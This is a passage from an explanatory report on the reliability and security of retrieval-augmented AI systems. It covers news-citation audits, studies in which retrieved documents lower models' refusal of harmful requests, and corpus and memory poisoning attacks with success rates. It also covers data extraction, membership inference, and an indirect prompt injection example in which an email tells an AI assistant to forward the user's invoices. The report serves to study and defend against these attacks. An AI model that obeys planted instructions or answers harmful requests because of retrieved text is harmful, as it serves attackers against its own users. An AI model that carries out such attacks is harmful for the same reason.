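With 52 questions, one answer changes a figure by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. All five models date from 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

Adding passages also made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100 percent without retrieval to 18.6 percent with it, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of this drop is expected, because the passages often contain the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of passages may also make a model more confident.

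On three larger question sets, leading models answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases where the context was insufficient, so abstaining in all such cases would be too strict. Some of these answers were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined a partial answer in the passages with the model's own memory. Many of these replies would suit a user who wants the right answer, but not a law firm that wants every statement supported by its own files.

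Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question with the model's own confidence, and let the operator choose how cautious the system should be. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10 percent. Training a model to abstain was less successful. They trained Mistral-7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, but its abstention rate on one set of multi-step questions fell from 11.8 percent before training to at most 2.2 percent afterwards.

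### Audits of deployed assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised the largest of these audits with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists assessed 2,709 complete answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of fact from opinion, rating each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

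They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant issue, % | Significant sourcing issue, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 675 | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30 | 15 |

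Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. About 18 percent of the other three assistants' answers had significant sourcing issues. The rating covers missing sources, unverifiable claims about sources, and citations that do not support the text. It applies to the whole answer, so it cannot be converted into citation precision or recall.

These answers have faults similar to several in the Peru profile. In one reply about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed claims to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme was also satire, so even a correct link would have been a poor basis for the answer. Gizmodo describes a Copilot reply that relied on a real BBC article from 2006 to say that a vaccine trial was currently under way.

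Results varied widely with the subject of the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the broadcasters' additional local questions.

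The audit shows that serious errors were common in assistants' answers about news at the time, but its percentages depend on how it was set up. Each prompt included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and ordinary users may not make such requests. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, since the report's recommendations include more control over how assistants use publishers' content. Deciding whether an issue is significant also takes judgement.

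Significant issues fell from 51 percent of answers in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in its part of the international one. In the earlier study, according to DW, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results to the international audit. The detailed rates above describe assistants from mid-2025, and developers have replaced many of the underlying models since then.

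### What citations do for readers

A citation helps a reader catch these errors only if the reader opens it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports survey results from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. In 27 markets, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines.

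The 4 percent includes people who do not use chatbots for news. Weekly use was only 10 percent in the wider survey, so the rate among users could be several times higher. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both figures are self-reported, and a person who clicks does not necessarily check the claim.

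Citations may affect trust even when nobody opens them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links readers' trust in AI answers to the news brands cited. If a familiar name makes an answer more believable, a wrong citation can do more harm than no citation. Errors can also reduce trust in the publisher. In separate BBC research that the EBU report cites, 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. These surveys do not isolate the effect of a citation, which would require showing people the same answer with and without it.

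## How ordinary retrieved text can make a model less safe

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, but much of this training uses questions with no documents attached. A model that refuses a harmful question on its own may answer it after a search adds a few encyclopedia paragraphs, even if nobody has tampered with them. Harmless text can also impair a model's judgement on tasks unrelated to refusal, and an agent may then act on the mistake.

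### Refusals with and without documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. Each model answered each question once without retrieved text and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs from a BM25 search, and a safety classifier judged the responses. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe responses markedly more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and those responses spread from seven of 16 risk categories to all 16.

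Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two models checked the retrieved text, and both flagged harmful material for only 5.3 percent of the questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
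| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

The first column covers all the questions, and the other two split them by whether the search returned harmless or harmful documents. For Llama-3-8B, 94.7 percent of the questions returned harmless documents, and 7.9 percent of the responses to them were unsafe. The other 5.3 percent returned harmful documents, and 31.5 percent of those responses were unsafe. This gives the overall rate of 9.2 percent, with about four fifths of the unsafe responses coming from questions that returned harmless documents. The rates in the last column partly reflect the subject of the questions, because most of the harmful documents concerned malware.

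An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed harmless documents. In some, the model had used a document for the opposite of its intended purpose. For example, it turned a text on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added material from its own memory, despite instructions to use only the documents.

Harmless documents did not make Zephyr or Gemma less safe, but Zephyr was already unsafe without them. Gemma's result is only partly reassuring, because with retrieval it also refused 22.2 percent of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often on the false grounds that the documents contained nothing relevant.

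### Agents with access to search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, with agents that were built on the same models and could decide whether to search Wikipedia or the open web. On one of two sets of harmful requests, the models refused 75 to 90 percent of the time without search, 57 to 68 percent with Wikipedia and 47 to 72 percent with the web. Other researchers have called this effect "safety devolution". On 250 harmless prompts, search made no significant difference to one model's safety score.

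Yu and colleagues also claim that agents with search often behave less safely than models with their refusal training deliberately disabled. The refusal rates they report support this mainly for questions about social bias. On both sets of harmful requests, every agent refused at least slightly more often than its model did with refusal training disabled.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated retrieval from the decision to search by comparing two systems. One always retrieved documents for the user's request, and the other let the model choose whether to search. These are the percentages of harmful responses to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful instructions.

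| Model | No retrieval | Always retrieves | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

The largest Qwen model was about as safe when acting as an agent as it was without retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B became less safe after further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions. The share of its responses as an agent that were harmful rose from 27.3 to 36.3 percent, and it searched more often.

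### Attempts to replicate the effect in 2026

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with random harmless documents. All five models produced the most harmful responses when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Every model was safest with random documents.

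This only partly supports the earlier finding that harmless documents raise the risk. The two studies used different models, judges of harm and definitions of a harmless document. An and colleagues counted a document as harmless if two models did not flag it, so some may have contained useful details that the newer benchmark would have excluded.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a broader effect in eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Even web pages that warned against a harmful behaviour increased compliance with requests for it, by an average of 25 percent compared with no retrieval. The increase was largest when the page was relevant to the request. Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several leading closed models, but their main results, like those of *RAG-Safety-Bench*, come from open models released in 2024 and 2025,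 so the size of the effect in the leading models of 2026 is uncertain.

### Why refusals weaken

An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over because it rarely includes documents. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with search switched on, using a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary questions. Its harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell to 0.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But the trained agent used search on only 4.9 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 68.6 percent for the agent trained on accuracy alone, so much of the gain may come from searching less rather than from handling documents more safely. The experiment also lacked a model given the same safety training without search, so it cannot show that the lack of documents in safety training caused the problem.

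Another explanation is that a model with sources in front of it may treat a harmful request as a summarising task, without considering whether it should answer. Yu and colleagues found that one retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and that more documents or a more accurate search made little further difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refuses less often when it has tools available, and less often still when it is instructed to act. Part of the decline in agents' safety may therefore be unrelated to what they retrieve.

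The results with random documents also fit this explanation. Models given random documents declined more often because the documents lacked the information, and less often because the request was dangerous. For example, Phi-4 refused one violent question on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but when it had documents about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. A model that treats the request as a search for information will seem safe until it gets documents that contain the information.

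Retrieved text might also draw the model's attention away from the system's safety instructions, but none of these experiments measured how much attention the instructions received. Random documents also take up attention, yet they produced the safest behaviour. Adding safety instructions to the agents of Yu and colleagues had mixed results. On the harmful requests described above, it raised refusals by a Llama web agent from 61 to 82 percent, the same as without search, while refusals by a Mistral web agent stayed below 60 percent.

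The evidence suggests that a change of task combined with relevant text better explains why retrieved text can make a model less safe than prompt length or lost attention alone. It does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B reacted to on-topic documents much more strongly than Llama did.

### Reasoning models in noisy contexts

Refusal rates cover only requests that a model should turn down. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and what they call alignment. They gave the models each problem alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, or with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that problem. They removed distractors that might have helped. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

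| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline loss of "up to 80%" comes from the last row. These averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply, and the small model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores describes the typical dataset more fairly, and it falls from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large loss of 45 percent.

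Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but the low scores they cite came from tests with hard distractors. On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Other results support the claim better. For example, on a test of whether models express a wish for self-preservation, random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5. A low score on such tests may still reflect confusion about the question more than a change in what the model would do.

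The researchers then gave the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. Tools improved results on clean problems, but with any kind of distractor the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues attribute this to three causes, which they did not test separately: agents treat whatever a tool returns as reliable evidence, a wrong idea from one step enters the plan for the next, and a misleading context can prompt further searches that bring in more irrelevant text.

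### From a stale policy page to a mistaken refund

An invented case shows how a single honest error could cause this. A shop accepted returns within 60 days until March 2026, when it shortened the period to 30. An employee published the new rule but forgot to remove the old page from the collection that the shop's customer service agent searches. A customer asks to return a $180 coat after 45 days.

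| Step | What the agent does | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the returns policy and receives the old page | A date or an "outdated" label on the page |
| 2 | Reads "60 days" and concludes that the coat qualifies | A second search that finds the new rule |
| 3 | Uses the payment tool to refund $180 | A 30-day limit in the payment system, or approval by an employee |
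| 4 | Records that the customer qualified under the 60-day policy | A later audit of refunds |

If the shop used a system that only answered questions, an employee might read "Returns are accepted within 60 days", open the cited page and notice that it was old. The agent makes the same mistake in step 2, but nobody reads its conclusion before it sends the refund in step 3. The customer sees the refund but has little reason to object.

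The checks described so far would not catch this error. The agent's reasoning is faithful to the page, and its citation would be accurate. The request is ordinary, so a test of refusals would not cover it. The agent will also repeat the mistake until someone finds the old page. If the shop receives 500 return requests a week and 8 percent arrive between days 31 and 60, the agent will wrongly refund 40 customers a week.

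A search tool may not warn the model when the collection contains no answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that a search still returns its highest-ranked passages in such cases. They made the tool return a one-sentence refusal instead. With this change, two Qwen3 models abstained on 97 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 23 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 57 percent, up from 28 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained only 2 percentage points more often, because they answered from memory instead. An instruction in the system prompt raised their abstention rate by 16 points.

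Those experiments used general-knowledge questions, and a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular shop's returns policy. More importantly, the tool has to detect when it has nothing suitable to return. Realistic detectors did much worse than one that was given the right answer, and an old policy page would probably look like an excellent match.

Experiments provide some evidence that misleading text disrupts tasks of this type. Lee and colleagues found that hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.8 to 25.2 on retail tasks that require tools, but only from 52.0 to 44.0 on similar airline tasks. These distractors were synthetic texts, not outdated policies, so the figures do not measure how often a stale page would lead to a wrong refund.

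The note in step 4 can spread the error further if the agent consults records of earlier cases. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that switched from a safe action to an unsafe one after retrieving harmless records of past tasks. An agent may repeat the action that such a record describes where it no longer fits. Even if a shop employee deleted the old page, the agent could still find dozens of notes that mention a 60-day policy.

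### Safeguards tested with retrieval switched on

Testing a model's safety without retrieval can overstate some risks and miss others. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered plain harmful questions more often when documents were present, but most adversarial prompts developed against it without documents failed once documents were added.

Researchers have tested several safeguards that leave retrieval on. Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe search queries in the Qwen2.5-7B agent trained only for accuracy, which lowered harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 36.3 to 31.1 percent. Removing unsafe documents lowered them only to 35.2 percent, as might be expected if most unsafe responses occur when the retrieved documents are harmless. Nawal and colleagues filtered requests and responses and also tried summarising the retrieved pages, but compliance with harmful requests remained elevated.

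These academic tests do not show which safeguards the developers of commercial models evaluate with search on. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only the refusals built into open models, without the filters and system instructions that a finished product normally adds. They left out commercial models because sending the harmful questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They invited researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

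## False documents planted in a collection, and private ones drawn out of it

The old returns policy stayed in the shop's collection by accident, but an attacker could plant a false one on purpose. This is called corpus poisoning, and it requires some way to add pages to the collection. An attacker who can only ask questions may still be able to learn what the collection contains, including private documents.

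*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) lists several goals of poisoning, including changing the answer to a chosen question, jamming (making the system fail to answer) and backdoors, which take effect only when a query contains a particular trigger. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows about the system and by how many documents the attack needs, from several per question down to one. Most of the experiments below concern false claims meant to change one answer. The next section covers planted commands, which are a separate problem.

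### The two conditions for a planted document

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to answer that Keiko Fujimori took office on July 27, 2026, a day too early. The planted document has to be among the k passages that the search returns for the question, and once it is in the context window it has to change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Theirs was the first full statement of the attack. For a single planted document,

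P(success) = P(retrieved) · P(answer changes | retrieved)

If the search returns the planted document for 90 percent of the ways users phrase the question, and the model then gives the false date half the time, the attack works 45 percent of the time.

Zou and colleagues compared attacks that met only one condition with attacks that met both. The table shows results for questions from Google users. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages.

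| Planted texts | Share of retrieved passages that were planted, % | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters selected only to be retrieved | 99 | 1 |
| False claims, with nothing added to help retrieval | 48 | 69 |
| Texts designed for both conditions | 96 | 97 |

The false claims in the middle row succeeded more often than expected from their share of the passages, because the model sometimes followed them even when genuine passages were present. On another dataset, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, false claims were nearly always retrieved without any help and succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore not need to take extra steps to meet the retrieval condition.

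### What PoisonedRAG assumed

The attacker in this study could not read the collection or send questions to the model, and in the more restricted version had no access to the search component either. They knew the target question, chose a false answer and could add five texts to the collection. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in three datasets, whose collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Across all eight models, the success rate was between 88 and 99 percent.

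The size of the collection gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 21 million passages from the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it still succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time. A planted text competes only with the passages that score well for its question, so millions of texts about other subjects make no difference. This also makes the attack hard to notice. Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3 percent retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

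The attack still succeeded 79 to 93 percent of the time when GPT-4 reworded the questions, so the attacker usually didn't need to know their exact wording.

The number of retrieved passages mattered much more. When the system retrieved five passages, five planted texts could fill every place, and on two of the three datasets they filled at least 96 percent of the places. The model then had almost no genuine text to compare with the false claim, which appeared several times in different words. The experiments on repeated reports suggest that such repetition is persuasive in itself. When the system retrieved 50 passages, the planted texts made up about a tenth of them, and the attack's success rate on the dataset of multi-page questions fell from 99 to 41 percent. Retrieving more passages makes planted texts more likely to be included but less likely to determine the model's answer.

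*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further and claims that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the right answer. The result with 50 passages does not refute this, because many of the 45 genuine passages may not have contained the answer. But "only" is probably too strong, because a single planted text has often worked in later tests.

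Zou and colleagues also tested an agent that decided when to search and could search repeatedly. The attack succeeded 72, 58 and 52 percent of the time on the three datasets. The researchers don't isolate the reason for the lower rates, but an agent that writes its own queries may retrieve passages the attacker didn't plan for.

### Splitting and reranking

The PoisonedRAG experiments sent the search results straight to the model. Many working systems first split documents into passages and then rerank the results, and either step can remove a planted text or push it down the list. *Confundo* (2026) objects that researchers often tested earlier attacks on very short documents, which need no splitting. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), though mainly about planted instructions, similarly objects that earlier tests bypassed reranking.

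Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added both steps. They compared PoisonedRAG with two other published attacks, RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, and with a new attack of their own. These are the success rates against GPT-4o on questions from Google users:

| Attack | Search only, % | With splitting and reranking, % |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
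| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| The new attack | 92.8 | 92.2 |

The first three rows are good evidence that a high success rate against a simple system may not carry over to a more complete one. The last row shows that splitting and reranking do not reliably stop an attacker who prepares for them. However, that attacker needed more access than the attacker in the original study, either to open models similar to the system's own or to its reranker's scores.

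The drop may also be larger than it would be in practice. Nie and colleagues tested passages of 128 to 512 characters, or roughly 20 to 90 English words. PoisonedRAG's false claims were about 30 words long, so splitting text into the shortest passages would often cut a claim in two. A passage of a few hundred tokens would usually keep a claim whole. The comparison adds splitting and reranking at the same time, so it does not show how much protection would remain with longer passages.

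Hybrid search, which combines embedding search with word matching, can also interfere with an attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) studied an attack that needs the system to retrieve two planted documents together. Embedding search alone retrieved the pair in 38 percent of cases, and none of the hybrid setups tested ever did. An attack that needs only one document is easier, and an attacker who expected word matching could prepare for it.

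### Newer models and one planted text

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) allowed the attacker a single document of at most 100 words. They tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three datasets, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The system retrieved five passages, so at least four were genuine. The next table shows the range across the three datasets for five of the models. The last column uses the most successful of four false-claim attacks, including PoisonedRAG, for each dataset.

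| Model | PoisonedRAG with one text, % | Most successful false-claim attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61–73 | 86–94 |
| GPT-4o | 25–44 | 41–67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66 | 80–91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46 | 69–91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49 | 48–60 |

PoisonedRAG's rates are far lower than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that models have become harder to mislead, because the attacker now had one text instead of five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were also more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to the most successful attack. The last column somewhat overstates the danger from an attacker who does not know which model the system uses. The attack that worked best on GPT-5.5 had rates of 69 to 91 percent on that model but only 46 to 60 percent on DeepSeek-V4-flash.

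*Semantic Chameleon* also found that attack success rates varied widely between models, from 46.7 percent against GPT-5.3 to 93.3 percent against Llama 4. It used only 15 attack scenarios per model, so these rates correspond to 7 and 14 successes.

The system prompt can matter as much as the model. Zou and colleagues told the model to answer from the supplied passages. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DisarmRAG*, tested five earlier attacks on three models. When they added common instructions to the system prompt, such as to check the passages for false information and to use real-world knowledge, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 82.3 to 22.3 percent.

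Those were general-knowledge questions, so the models had often learned an answer in training and could check the retrieved text against it. A model has not learned the contents of a company's internal price list or a hospital's protocols, so an employee who plants a false figure in one of these documents may succeed more often than these results suggest.

### When a mention counts as a success

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. By that rule, the reply "Fujimori took office on July 28, although one page gives July 27" counts as a success, even though it rejects the false date and warns the reader about it.

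Zou and colleagues checked the rule by reading the answers themselves. In the version without access to the search component, their count was within five percentage points of the automatic one for all five models they checked. They had told the models to keep their answers short, which leaves little room to mention a claim and reject it, so the rule may work less well with models that write longer answers or discuss disagreements between sources.

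Nie and colleagues report that, with PoisonedRAG and search only, 88.2 percent of GPT-4o's answers contained the false answer and 32.6 percent contained the right one. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers contained both, since the figures add up to 120.8 percent. Some of those answers may have misled a reader, while others may have mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

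Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, use a language model to judge whether an answer endorses the false claim or only mentions it. They also compare answers to the same question with and without the planted text, since a model can give the attacker's answer through an ordinary mistake. Rates published without these checks are better read as upper estimates of how often a model accepted the claim.

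### Planted pages on the open web

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can add text to the open web more easily than to a company's collection. Zou and colleagues mention fake news, malicious websites and edits to Wikipedia as possible routes. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. The estimate does not measure how many of those edits would reach an AI system's answers.

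In the experiments, the researchers put their texts directly into the index, which skips most of the work of reaching a web assistant. On the web, a search engine first has to index the page and then rank it above its competitors. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the engine indexes a planted page, a 10 percent chance that it then ranks the page high enough to be retrieved, and a 70 percent chance that the model repeats the claim once it has the page. The attack would succeed 3.5 percent of the time on the web, but 70 percent of the time in a laboratory test that starts with the page already in the prompt. Two studies of the same attack can therefore reach very different conclusions if they start at different points.

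The risk also depends on how many other pages cover the subject. Hundreds of news sites reported Fujimori's inauguration, so an attacker would probably find it hard to fill the top results with five false pages. A question about a little-known firm may have only two or three relevant pages, and an attacker who published five more could supply most of what the model reads. An average over randomly selected questions can therefore understate the risk for obscure subjects and overstate it for well-covered ones. Attackers also have good reason to choose questions that few other pages answer.

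Getting a false document ranked highly is probably difficult, since there is little good evidence that even honest optimisation for AI search makes a page easier to find for long. Publishing the same false claim on many sites may work better, because models can treat copies as independent support.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the threat is. Zou and colleagues call RAG "extremely vulnerable" to their attack, while Dai and colleagues and Nie and colleagues found that the same kind of attack usually failed under conditions they consider more realistic. Both later papers also introduce a stronger attack, so their authors have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of earlier ones. The results are compatible if an attack's success depends mainly on how well the attacker anticipated the particular system. None of these laboratory rates is an estimate of how often people using a web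 assistant receive a planted answer.

### A false entry in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes from one session to use in later ones. This memory is stored text, separate from the knowledge in the model's parameters. Mishra and colleagues describe long-term memory that stores past experiences as embeddings and retrieves the relevant ones, much as RAG retrieves documents. They list memory poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulative entries in the memory, among the main risks of agents that search.

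The same two conditions apply, since the attack works only if the assistant retrieves the false entry and the entry changes an answer or action. But the attacker may not need direct access to the store, because the assistant can write the false entry itself by reading a planted page and saving a note about it. The note may also omit the source, so "Fujimori took office on July 27" looks the same whether it came from a government registry or from a page an attacker published last week.

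A planted web page affects a conversation only if the search returns it, and its effect ends with that conversation unless something saves it. A memory entry can return for months. Suppose an assistant retrieves a false entry in 5 percent of later sessions, and the entry changes the answer in 40 percent of those. Each session then has a 2 percent chance of going wrong because of it. Over n independent sessions, the probability of at least one error is

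1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

Over 100 sessions, the chance of at least one error is 87 percent, and the expected number of errors is two. A test of a single session would almost certainly miss the problem.

The real risk could be higher because the errors may not be independent. If the assistant saves a summary of each session, a wrong answer based on one false entry can create a second, as with the shop agent's refund notes. The two entries may later look like separate sources confirming the same claim.

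### Documents the user was not meant to see

An assistant can disclose a private document without any attack. Suppose a company indexes all its files, including a confidential plan to close one of its offices. An employee at that office asks, "What will change for my team next year?" The plan is the most relevant document, so the search returns it and the model summarises it accurately. The employee could not have opened the file, but the index did not record who was allowed to read it, and the search used the assistant's access instead of the employee's.

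Retrieval can make an old permission mistake much more harmful. A file accidentally shared with the whole company might have gone unnoticed for years in a folder nobody visited. Embedding search finds it as soon as someone asks a question on the same subject, even if they don't know the file exists. Faithfulness checks do not catch the leak, because the answer matches the document.

A system can also disclose text to someone who is allowed to use the assistant but not to read its sources. For example, a customer-service assistant might use internal notes to write a short reply, and a customer might get it to repeat the notes. This is called extraction. The model cannot reveal a passage it never receives, so an attacker has to get the private passage retrieved and then get the model to reproduce it. These steps mirror the two conditions for poisoning.

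An extraction rate can measure how often the assistant repeats stored text or how much of the collection the attacker obtains. Suppose an attacker asks 100 questions of a collection of 10,000 passages. Sixty answers each reproduce one stored passage, but because of repeats they contain only 20 different passages. The attack succeeded in 60 percent of attempts and extracted 0.2 percent of the collection. Even a very small share can do serious harm if it includes a password or a patient's diagnosis.

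Sensitive information can leak through the search index and the logs of users' queries as well as through answers, according to Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A query such as "What are the side effects of my HIV medication?" is private even if every retrieved document is public. The index is a risk because embeddings do not hide the text they represent. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe embedding inversion attacks, which reconstruct the original text from its vector. A company that protects its documents but not their embeddings may therefore still expose the documents' contents.

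### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular document is in the collection. They may already have its text. If the collection holds a cancer clinic's patient records, learning that it includes a certain person's record reveals that the person is a patient there. A publisher might use the same method to check whether a company has put the publisher's articles into a collection without permission.

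The attacker asks questions that the document would help to answer and looks for signs that the system retrieved it. Mu and colleagues list the confidence scores attached to answers as one such sign. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the document is public, because the model may have learned its contents in training, and much stronger evidence when it includes an accurate detail found only in a private record.

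How much a positive result means depends on how likely the document was to be there in the first place. Let T be the share of documents in the collection that the test correctly identifies, F the share of outside documents that it wrongly identifies, and π the probability, before the test, that the document is in the collection. Then

P(in the collection | positive result) = πT / [ πT + (1 − π)F ]

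A test might flag 80 percent of the documents that are in the collection (T = 0.8) and 10 percent of those that are not (F = 0.1). If half of the documents tested are in the collection, a positive result is right 89 percent of the time. If only one in 100 is in the collection, a positive result is right about 7 percent of the time, because false alarms from the other 99 outnumber the correct identifications. The test could therefore work poorly for finding the clinic's patients in a whole city but still seriously harm someone the attacker already suspects of being treated there.

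## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted document can contain a command instead of a false claim. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, and a message from a stranger contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. If the agent does so, the stranger has used the agent's access to the mailbox without needing a password. This is indirect prompt injection, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types the instruction into the chat.

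### How a document can pass for a command

Instructions and retrieved text reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model has learned to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in the network stops a sentence in an email from affecting the next token in the same way as a sentence from the user.

A model can't ignore every instruction it retrieves, because many ordinary tasks depend on them. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. Another may ask it to deal with requests from their accountant. A request for the March invoices is then legitimate if the accountant wrote it, but the same words from a stranger would be an attack.

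The model therefore has to infer who wrote a text and how much authority the user meant to give that person. The context window may contain little reliable evidence of either, since a sender's name is also text, and someone writing a web page can claim to be the operator.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases in which the system also treats data as an instruction. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into such a command, the visitor can type part of a command and make the database run it.

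Databases have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill it, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A language model has no separate slot for data. Developers can label a document as data, train the model to prefer the operator's instructions, or try to detect attacks. Each makes a successful attack less likely, but he thinks it very possible that none will ever eliminate the risk. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have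 solved browser-based prompt injection*.

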